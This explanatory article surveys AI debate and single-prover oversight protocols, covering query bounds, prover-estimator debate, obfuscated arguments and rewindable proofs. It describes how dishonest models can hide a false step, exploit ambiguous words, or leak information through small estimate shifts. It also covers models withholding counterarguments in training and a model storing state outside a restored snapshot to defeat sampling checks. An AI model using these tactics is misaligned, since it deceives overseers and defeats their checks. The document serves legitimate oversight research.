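The judge has read 23 bits in total. The challenger wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the last one and the defender gave it the value 1, which contradicts the defender's claim. Otherwise, the defender wins.

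If the true answer is 0, an honest defender writes the correct values and the challenger can't win. If the true answer is 1, the defender must either write 1 at the last gate or get some gate wrong, and an honest challenger points to that gate. The same argument works for a circuit of any size, so the debate query complexity is at most log(size) + 3, where log is base 2, and doubling the circuit's size raises this bound by one bit.

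The debaters could instead work back through the circuit from the last gate towards the circuit's inputs, taking turns to choose which input to follow at each gate, as in the halving games. The judge would then have to read the whole path. In a circuit with 2²⁰ gates whose longest path has 1,000 gates, the judge could have to read 1,001 bits, whereas cross-examination would still take 23.

The number of bits the judge reads can't be reduced much further. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can look at fewer than 2¹⁹ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on each of 2²⁰ input bits, some of those bits never affect this judge's verdict, so the judge is sometimes wrong. The judge therefore needs to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most a few bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the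 time.

The paper's main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide with a time-limited judge. For all these problems, O(log *n*) bits are enough, where *n* is the length of the question. This means that the number of bits grows at most in proportion to log *n*. No other problems can be decided with so few. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge a limited amount of fixed advice for each length of question.)

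To prove the first part, the researchers apply cross-examination to the judge's own working. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, which may be long. The defender then writes out, gate by gate, the working the judge would normally do to reach a verdict from the transcript, and the challenger points to one gate. If that working takes a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, or about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits.

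These numbers leave out part of a human judge's work. The judge has to know the plan of the circuit, because a gate's number is useless unless the judge knows what kind of gate it is and which gates feed it. The theorem also covers only exactly defined questions and debaters with unlimited computing power. The open problems the researchers list for this way of counting are human value judgments, debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models need as few queries.

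### Making the honest side's work feasible

The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which helps the honest debater as well as the dishonest one. To win the prime-counting game, for example, the challenger has to know how many primes there are in each range. A set of rules could satisfy the theorem even if the honest debater could win only by trying every possible solution to a problem, which no real model could do.

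Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the judge and the honest debater must both be able to finish their work in a reasonable time. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater's work grows only in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than the work of solving the problem. The honest debater must win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. Cross-examination meets these conditions. The honest defender does the work once and writes it down, and the honest challenger does it once and looks for a difference.

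The number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is. For the legal contracts that motivated the paper, training feedback on a whole contract would need human answers about only a few sentences. The debaters predict what people would say for all the other judgments. The instructions don't have to be fixed in advance. A model can propose its own plan and argue that it is right, and the other model can challenge any step of that argument.

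To gain this efficiency, the defender has to write out the full argument in a form that people could check given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that, in the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In the original narrowing debate, the coder had to explain only the function and the library call that the reviewer disputed.

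Some correct answers may have no such written argument of manageable length. A model might reach an answer by a route that even a patient team of experts couldn't follow, and doubly-efficient debate would then offer no way to defend it. Returning to narrowing debates would again let a dishonest debater give an *obfuscated argument*, one whose flaw neither debater can find. The newest protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), keeps the narrowing and makes honesty the best strategy for both sides, but only for claims that don't depend on small errors in their parts.

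### Steps on which people disagree

A gate has one correct value, but people often disagree about whether a clause is fair or a study is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the answer to such a question as the response of a person picked at random. A debater can then be right or wrong about the probability that this person says yes.

In one example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. The defender leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has such a flaw. If the challenger disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people. The defender wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the challenger wins.

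If nobody disputes the estimate, the debaters still have to record one answer, flawed or not, before they continue. The defender must not choose it. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that a dishonest debater who chose the outcome of every uncertain step could make each one plausible and still reach an almost impossible final result, but they left the problem open.

The newer protocol solves it with a shared random draw. Each side picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.51, the sum is 1.13 and the result is 0.13. This is below the estimate of 0.75, so they record that the study is flawed. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other can't influence the result.

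With this protocol, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, provided the honest side follows the rules. A majority verdict over repeated debates reduces both errors.

The protocol works only if the final result isn't too sensitive to small changes in people's answers. A number called *K* measures this sensitivity. If the chance of a yes to each question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a yes at the end must shift by less than *K* percentage points. Averaging many people's answers meets this requirement, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes doesn't, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

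The theorem shows that the number of human answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the work, but that number is very large. In the protocol as published, the judge needs 192*d*² log 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* and log is the natural logarithm. Even if *K* is only 1, that comes to about 20 million answers to one disputed question, and the defender would lose if its estimate were off by a sixth of a percentage point. For a *K* of 10, the judge would need about 2 billion answers. A sharper proof might bring these numbers down, and a version that the researchers formalised in Lean has different constants. As published, though, the theorem doesn't show that collecting the answers would be practical.

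Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a dishonest defender can also use the small margin of error to give the judge information unrelated to the question. It does this by shifting its estimates too slightly to affect its chance of winning. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A correct verdict therefore doesn't limit what else the judge may come to believe from reading the transcript. The paper's partial remedy is to have the challenger also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds.

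### What the judge can confirm

The guarantees of debate depend on a correct answer at the last step, agreement about what the steps mean, and a capable debater arguing for the true side. A human judge can confirm some of these conditions much better than others.

When the last step is a fact to look up, like the version number, or a piece of simple logic, like the gate, the judge can confirm the answer directly. When it is a matter of judgment, the theorems treat whatever people would say as correct. If people are sometimes wrong, being right on average offers little protection, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. People who judge 99% of steps correctly would still misjudge about ten steps in a 1,000-step argument. A dishonest defender who knows what kind of error people overlook can make its false step an error of that kind. The judge will then approve the step even when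 the honest challenger points to it. A dishonest challenger can likewise point to a correct step that people tend to reject.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this problem as future work in their slides on doubly-efficient debate. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, which would correct individual slips but not a mistake most people make. Seeing a step on its own can also make it harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

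It is harder to agree on what statements mean in a debate held in words than in one about a circuit, where everyone knows the plan before the debate starts. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that a lemma on page 1,729 contains the first mistake. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether an object called the "free functor" is unique. Both accept that it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. The debater who objected can't then reject one of the accepted statements, because it has already said where the first mistake is.

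The judge has confirmed only the form of the argument. The judge can't tell whether "unique" means the same thing in every line, or whether the statements that both debaters accepted are true. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they considered it an open question whether people could judge such steps well enough for the honest debater to win. They had a similar worry about a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Such a judge is still powerful in theory, but people might make more mistakes when they see so little of the debate.

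The judge is least able to confirm that the challenger is competent. Suppose the defender in the 23-bit debate has written a false value somewhere, but the challenger misses it and names a correct gate. The judge reads 23 bits, finds nothing wrong and accepts a false claim. The judge would have seen the same thing if the claim had been true. Chen and colleagues object to debate because it assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they look for methods that need only one prover.

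Irving and colleagues would have the same model play both sides, so that neither is stronger. This prevents a liar from outclassing its opponent, but both debaters can still miss the same flaw or hold back. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train a model that does AI research. The developer would need evidence that the model isn't avoiding good moves in training, for example by never trying certain counterarguments to keep people from learning of them.

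The people who train the models can look for evidence of whether a model is holding back, but a judge reading one transcript can't. Buhl and colleagues suggest keeping the defender fixed and training the challenger further. If the defender's rewards hardly fall, this is some evidence that it had not been holding back. They say they don't yet know how to get a firm guarantee. The opponent matters even more once a model is in use, because the plan for doubly-efficient debate has no human judge at that stage, and the model's answer stands unless the opponent objects.

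## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

To expose a false argument, an honest debater has to find its flaw. The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always do this. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debate experiments that OpenAI researchers ran in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for capable machines.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Two debaters who understood the physics argued before a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. At first the debaters exchanged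 short messages with no other rules, and the debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The liars avoided the weak parts of their arguments. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the liar asked what that meant and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which questions were still unanswered.

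The researchers therefore made debaters set out their arguments as a few short claims. The opponent objected to particular claims, the next round dealt with only one objection, and the last round decided the debate. Liars then began to exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, a liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "Iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone does displace more water, because it sinks lower, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more, but the amount they displace doesn't change. The liar used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack.

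Cross-examination helped with this ambiguity, since the honest debater could ask a copy of the liar from before the dispute which meaning it intended. People can't copy themselves, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Another rule dealt with probabilities. Suppose something is 98% likely, and the honest debater says so while the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore replaced winning and losing with a score that heavily punishes confident mistakes.

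The remaining problem showed up when Beth Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes knew this argument had to be wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

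### Hiding one false step among many

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that liars could often create this situation deliberately. They called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument has so many steps that checking a few is unlikely to turn up a false one.
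- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A liar claims that it is prime. The honest debater can show that it isn't without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. Computers can quickly run similar tests on a 617-digit number, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor a number like RSA-2048.

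The liar exploits that difference. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, and for RSA-2048 that leaves about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, exactly one of which is a prime factor. The liar divides the candidates into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, and the honest debater must choose which to dispute. Choosing correctly every time would amount to factoring the number, so the honest debater has to guess. The liar then divides the disputed half in two, and they repeat this until one candidate is left. After 1,024 guesses, the probability that it is the real factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Otherwise, the judge sees a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048, just as the liar said, and the liar wins.

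A liar can do the same in formal logic with any false claim F. Let A be a statement that neither debater can judge and that is about as likely to be true as false. The liar argues that A is true, and that if A is true then so is F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two statements is false. It is the second if A is true, and the first if A is false. The liar can split each statement again in a similar way, using new statements in place of A. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

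### What the judge learns from a valid step

A judge who checks one of these 1,024 statements at random will find it true 1,023 times out of 1,024. If every statement in an honest argument is true, a judge who began with even odds should be 50.02% sure of the conclusion after finding one true statement. Limiting the risk of missing the false statement to 5% would take 3,067 random checks, about three times as many as there are statements. But a debate judge normally accepts an argument if the opponent can't show a flaw in it, and so would accept this false claim after seeing only one valid step.

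If the judge instead rejected an argument whenever the opponent insisted that it had a flaw somewhere, liars could defeat true arguments by saying exactly what an honest debater says against an obfuscated one. True arguments can be long and fragile too. For each of two honest arguments about the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 claims, which was less than half of the full argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably too much to ask.

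In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater might still win by explaining that errors in the proof behind a primality test would be much easier to find than the factors, so failing to find an error would count in the proof's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore didn't expect this example to defeat debate. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. An expert may feel that an argument approaches a problem in an odd way, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

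They concluded that a judge should trust an argument only if it is short enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The estimator no longer has to find the false step.

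1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely each answer is to be right.
2. The prover splits its claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives each part a probability, which may depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
4. The prover picks a part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That part becomes the new claim, and the prover splits it in turn. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the claim is true.

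The prover earns points by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability for a claim is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 20% chance, but its probabilities for the parts imply 90%. The prover gains points if it said 20% was too low and loses points if it said 20% was too high. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the probabilities for the parts. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds are worth more points, so a prover who has always been honest can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the judge.

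In the factoring debate, the estimator can't determine which half of the candidates contains the factor. It can assign a 50% chance that the lower half contains none, and a 100% chance that the upper half contains one if the lower half doesn't. These probabilities are consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime. To gain an advantage, the liar would have to say whether 50% is too high or too low, which requires knowing where the factor is. It can only guess, so its gains and losses cancel out on average.

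Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often tell which parts of a program are likely to have one, and ask for tests. If a programmer writes code so tangled that neither can tell where it fails, the reviewer can give each part a low probability of being correct, and the programmer can't reliably say which of these probabilities is too low.

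### What the estimator has to know

The factoring example is easy for the estimator because the prover knows nothing useful about the parts. In general, a prover may know a lot about some of the parts, so the estimator's probabilities must account for everything the prover could use against the estimator.

The proof that this is possible starts with an estimator that considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test built from the prover's own abilities can distinguish these estimates from the truth, the estimator shifts its probabilities to correct the difference. The number of corrections is limited, and once no such test remains, the prover has no profitable strategy, because any such strategy would itself be a test. The finished estimator applies the corrections by running the prover's strategy a limited number of times, so it needs about as much computation as the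 prover.

Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it. "Comparable" also allows for a large difference, because the main theorem's limit on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2²ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is about a million, so the prover must split claims into only a few parts at a time.

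The two guarantees are about the prover's expected reward. Here *d* is the number of times the prover splits a claim, and ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its parts:

- *Completeness*: a prover that knows the right answers and splits its claims in a stable way can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
- *Soundness*: for any prover, some estimator of comparable cost can limit the prover's average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin η.

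If ρ is 4 and the prover splits claims three times, an honest prover can expect 1/256. One that answers only 80% of questions correctly gets at most 0.8/256, plus the margin η. The margin therefore has to be smaller than the difference, 1/1,280. Since the limit on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², this alone contributes a factor of more than 1.6 million. The theorem describes how the required work grows for large arguments, and checking every step of a small one would take less work.

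Soundness also holds only on average over many questions. This makes honesty the best strategy for a prover in training, but a judge can't use it to determine whether the answer to a particular question is right. The prover's knowledge must also be accessible to the estimator. In comments on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said that the prover and estimator should be similar models, and that a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator.

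### Why some true arguments lose

Suppose a true claim depends on 100 parts, all of which are true. A dishonest estimator says that the claim is certainly false. It says that exactly one part is false but it can't tell which, so each part has a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other, and the estimate for each part is off by only one percentage point. The honest prover can challenge only one part at a time, so it gains very little, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the claim.

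Completeness therefore requires *stability*. Suppose someone's beliefs about the parts are slightly wrong, giving a probability of at most ε to the wrong answer for each part. The claim is ρ-stable if such beliefs always give a probability of at most ρε to the wrong answer for the claim. In the example with 100 parts, ρ is 100, because errors of one percentage point in each part can add up to 100 percentage points in the claim.

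A majority vote is much more stable. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose 400 of 600 papers support it. At least 100 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. The worst an estimator can do is divide the 400 into four groups of 100 and give each group a 1% chance of being wrong, with never more than one group wrong at a time. Each paper then has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the claim has a 4% chance of failing, so ρ is 4.

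Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally defined stability incorrectly and fixed the error in July 2026. The original definition considered only estimators whose probabilities were nearly right regardless of the answers to earlier parts. This excluded the estimator with four groups, because once it learns that one paper in a group is wrong, it treats the other 99 as wrong too. If its errors couldn't come in groups like this, 1% errors would almost never overturn a majority of 400 to 200. The original definition therefore required errors to shrink between the parts and the claim, but the corrected one lets them grow by a factor of up to ρ.

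The condition excludes claims that depend on getting almost every part right. Most mathematical proofs are like this. So is a claim that rests on a majority of 50 papers out of 99, because one mistake reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical steps in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They also note that people should distrust an argument from noisy evidence if a tiny change in one part would overturn it. Scientists who combine the results of many studies often check for this by leaving out one study at a time.

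If an argument isn't stable, an honest prover may not be rewarded for a true answer. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the soundness proof doesn't depend on stability. A liar who presents an unstable argument still can't gain from it on average. Developers could notice the problem because the prover's average reward would fall below a known level.

This safety argument can fail when the evidence isn't independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under the original definition, a prover can make an argument stable if it has enough independent pieces of evidence for each small claim. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If a hundred studies all used the same faulty data, they could all be wrong, and a false claim could win. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether human judges can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

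### Whether better rules could save fragile arguments

Li and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a simpler check that works for each question separately. Their challenger calculates ρ, the claim's sensitivity to its parts, and the prover loses if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, favouring those that matter most, so it never has to know which part is false. In the example with 600 papers, it picks one of the 400 that the prover says support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 100 of these are wrong, so the challenger has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a wrong one. After three such rounds, the chance of catching the prover is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times brings the risk of missing a false claim below 5%.

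They also proved that no set of rules that treats human judgment as an oracle can do much better. Suppose a claim depends on 100 parts, each of those on 100 smaller ones, and each of those on 100 questions for a human, which makes a million questions in total. To be right at least 90% of the time, the judge and an honest challenger would together need the answers to at least 800,000 of them. For an argument with three levels of majority votes like the one above, they would need at least 52 answers.

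So the obfuscated arguments problem is not solved for fragile arguments. Barnes commented on the 2025 post that the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples. A judge can always avoid accepting false arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, so the difficulty in those examples was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could overcome their limit by using what the challenger knows.

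### How often this happens

The best evidence that obfuscated arguments are common still comes from experiments with human debaters in 2019 and 2020. These covered only one kind of physics question, and the researchers didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. In 2025, Barnes thought it plausible that the method for constructing such arguments doesn't work for every claim. The honest debaters in those experiments might also have done better with more stable arguments based on independent lines of evidence. Irving said in the same discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

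Experiments with language models can miss obfuscated arguments if their debates end too early. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debate on code and logic and found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later replies hardly changed the judge's accuracy. If one criticism is enough for the judge to decide, the debate never reaches the long chain of smaller claims in which a liar could hide a flaw. The paper advises checking, before using debate to train a model, whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. That check wouldn't rule out obfuscation, because a critic can be sure an answer is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

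Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models replaced the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the passage. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way these models learn, but models that can't split a claim sensibly are a poor test of that explanation. Guan and Hou also used shallow debates and didn't measure obfuscation.

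They propose testing for it directly, once training works on simpler cases, by using deep arguments that contain a hidden flaw. Irving likewise said in 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute hoped to build datasets for studying obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues list solving the problem among the conditions developers would have to meet before relying on debate to train a highly capable model.

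## One untrusted machine, checked by random sampling

Debate protects the judge only if one of the two machines exposes the other's errors. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Chen and colleagues point out that this may not be true in every setting. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* also argues that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. In both papers, from July and October 2026, a single untrusted model does the work without an opponent, and the judge checks a few randomly chosen pieces of it.

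Shamir's method for questioning a single prover needs answers that no person could give, and no other method can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved the second point in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, for an oracle whose answers are random, so that none can be worked out from the others. For some computations, the number of oracle answers the judge must look up grows in step with the length of the computation, so checking saves little over redoing the work. This is true even if the judge can question the prover over many rounds and the prover's own resources are limited.

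Random sampling works poorly when a result depends on every answer. Suppose a model collects people's answers to a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. It can reverse the result by changing one answer. A judge who looks up 22 answers at random has a 22 in a million chance of finding the changed one, and would need to look up 900,000 for a 90% chance. In a debate, an honest opponent could name the changed answer.

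### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, 601 of them say yes, and the computation reports whether more than half did. Changing any 100 answers (10%) still leaves at least 501 yeses, so the computation is 0.1-robust. A model would have to falsify at least 101 answers to reverse the result.

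A judge who looks up one of the model's listed answers at random then has a more than 10% chance of finding a false one. The chance that 22 random samples include no false answer is below 0.9²², or 9.8%, so 22 samples expose the false result more than 90% of the time, and 44 samples expose it more than 99% of the time. These numbers are the same for a billion answers, because only the share of false ones matters.

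The definition is more complicated when later questions depend on earlier answers, since one false answer can change the questions that follow. An answer then counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. A model could give one false answer early on and answer every later question truthfully, and this would count as a single error. The computation is robust only if its output is still correct in that case too.

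### Fixing the answers before the check

If the judge just asked the model for 22 of its answers, the model could give the true answer each time and still report a false result. It has to fix its whole list before it learns which entries the judge will check. The fastest protocol by Chen and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. The model carries out the computation and lists every question it needed answered, with the answer.
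2. It calculates a short code from the list and sends the judge only the code.
3. It proves that it knows a list that matches the code and that leads to the claimed result if the answers in it are right. For this it uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The model reveals them and shows that they belong to the list behind the code, and the judge looks up the true answers.

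The code comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two texts that produce the same string. The model hashes every entry, then hashes the strings in pairs, and repeats this until one string is left. To reveal one entry out of 2²⁰ (about a million), it sends the entry and 20 of the strings, from which the judge can recalculate the final one. If the model had changed the entry, the final string would be different.

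If ε is 10%, the judge looks up 20 answers and has a roughly 12% chance of missing a false result. Repeating the protocol reduces that chance. The judge's work depends on the length of the question and on ε, and hardly at all on the length of the computation.

The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could find two lists with the same hash and switch between them. Chen and colleagues have another version that holds against unlimited provers. It replaces the hash with a checksum that is never the same for two different lists if both are close to the correct one. People still answer only a few questions, but the checksum gets longer as the computation tolerates more wrong answers. If it tolerates 10%, the checksum can be as long as the list.

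They also have a protocol for fragile computations, in which the judge looks up only one answer. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, so that a false list of answers would disagree with the true one almost everywhere. A computer can extend a stored database into such a polynomial, but nobody can do this for human judgment.

### A record made to be checked and not read

Checking a sample of the answers doesn't show that the model calculated its result from them correctly, and checking a sample of the calculation's steps would probably miss a single wrong step. The model therefore has to encode its record in a form that spreads any difference over the whole text.

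For example, a record might contain only the numbers 3 and 5. The model draws a straight line with height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2, then writes down the line's height at positions 1 to 10: 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on up to 21. If the model changes the 5 to a 6, the list becomes 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on up to 30, and nine of the ten entries are different. Any change to the record alters at least nine entries, because two different straight lines cross at most once.

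The judge can also recover the original numbers without looking at them. If the entry at position 5 is 11 and the entry at position 8 is 17, the line rises by 2 at each step, so the entry at position 1 must be 3. The judge can therefore learn what the record contains even if the model has tampered with a few entries.

Real encodings use more complicated curves than straight lines. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the record contains every oracle answer and the result of every step of the calculation. The judge tests whether the encoded list is close to the encoding of a record in which every step follows from the ones before it and the last step gives the claimed result. The number of entries needed for this test grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. The judge then picks some of the oracle's questions at random and uses the model's help to recover each question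 and its recorded answer from the encoding. If the model gives false help, the probability that the judge recovers wrong entries without noticing a problem is at most 1/12.

A debate transcript is useful only if the judge understands it. A person can't interpret an entry in one of these encodings, because each entry mixes together numbers from the whole record. Software does the tests, and people only answer the sampled questions. Someone who trusts the software has good evidence that the result follows from people's answers, but may not know why it follows.

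### Restoring the model to a saved state

The October paper replaces the hash with the ability to save an AI model's complete state and return the model to that state later. Developers can do this to an AI model but not to an outside party. The paper calls a protocol that uses this ability a *rewindable interactive proof*.

The model computes its encoded record but doesn't send it. The judge saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on that question. Its answer to each possible question was therefore fixed when the judge saved the state, as if it had sent the whole record. Cross-examination in debate uses copies of a debater for the same purpose, but it also needs an opponent to choose which step to examine.

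For a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers, one run of the protocol needs 18 answers from the oracle and accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3. Three runs need 54 answers and lower this limit to 1/27, or 3.7%. The limit holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

Without hashes, the guarantee also doesn't depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. AI is increasing scrutiny of these assumptions, and the paper questions whether oversight should rely on them.

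Restoring the model can also save work. Widely used proof systems replace the judge's random questions with hashes, so a cheat can keep trying in private until it gets favourable questions. A model that the judge restores gets only one attempt per run, with the judge watching, so the protocol can use looser settings. When the researchers adapted an existing proof system called Flock in this way, the prover ran about twice as fast.

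The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the saved state. For example, it could record the judge's earlier questions in a file that the judge forgets to restore. It could then give false entries when the judge tests the calculation and true ones when the judge samples the answers. Many models now work as agents with access to files, websites and other programs, and the judge would have to restore all of these or cut off the model's access to them. The saved state must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses.

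A developer who runs the model on its own machines may be able to restore it to a saved state. A customer or regulator who reaches the model over the internet would have to trust the company to restore it honestly, whereas they could check a hash themselves. The paper also does not count the work of saving and restoring, although each restore of a large model means copying a lot of data.

### What checking costs

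To measure how much work the protocol takes, the researchers used the classifier from the 2018 digit game as the oracle. Given six random inked pixels from a picture and a candidate digit, the oracle returns yes if the classifier would predict that digit. Each computation queries the oracle on many random six-pixel sets from one picture and reports whether more than half of the answers are yes. The researchers ran the protocol on 50 pictures, increasing the number of answers per computation from 2⁸ to 2²⁶. At the largest sizes, they left out a few pictures that had too few different six-pixel sets.

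The judge looked up about 76 answers at every size. For the typical computation, which tolerated about 31% wrong answers, 77 random samples miss a false result with probability below 2⁻⁴¹. Including possible errors in testing the encoding, the total risk is below 2⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

| Oracle answers in the computation | Answers the judge looked up (median) | Judge's time compared with redoing the computation |
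|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) | 75 | 172 times as long |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 76 | 4 times as long |
| 2²² (about 4 million) | 76 | 1.2 times as long |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

Checking became faster than redoing the computation once the computation needed about 7 million answers from the classifier. The threshold was that high because the researchers had stored all the answers in advance, and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If a person had to give each answer, almost all the time would be spent on the answers, and checking could be faster once a computation needed more than a few hundred. At the largest sizes, the prover did about 60 times as much work as the plain computation required.

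The experiment measured the resources the protocol uses and didn't test whether it catches dishonest provers. The provers were ordinary programs, not language models, and they followed the protocol exactly, so the limit of one in a trillion comes from the mathematical proof.

The task also didn't need a prover. As the researchers point out, a judge who wants to know what most of the answers are can find out by directly sampling about as many as the protocol checks. The protocol is useful only when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next, and the experiment included no such case. The researchers had also picked pictures for which the result was robust and the classifier's majority answer was right. For a picture that the classifier usually misread, the protocol would have confirmed the wrong digit just as reliably.

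### When people are the oracle

If people take the classifier's place, the protocols treat whatever they answer as correct. A robust result may still hold if people are sometimes wrong. Suppose a result tolerates 10% wrong answers and people are wrong on 4% of the questions. The judge must then check that the model's list disagrees with people on no more than 6%. For a 90% chance of catching a list that exceeds this limit, the judge needs 38 samples, compared with 22 if people were always right. If people are wrong on more than 10% of the questions, no number of samples is enough.

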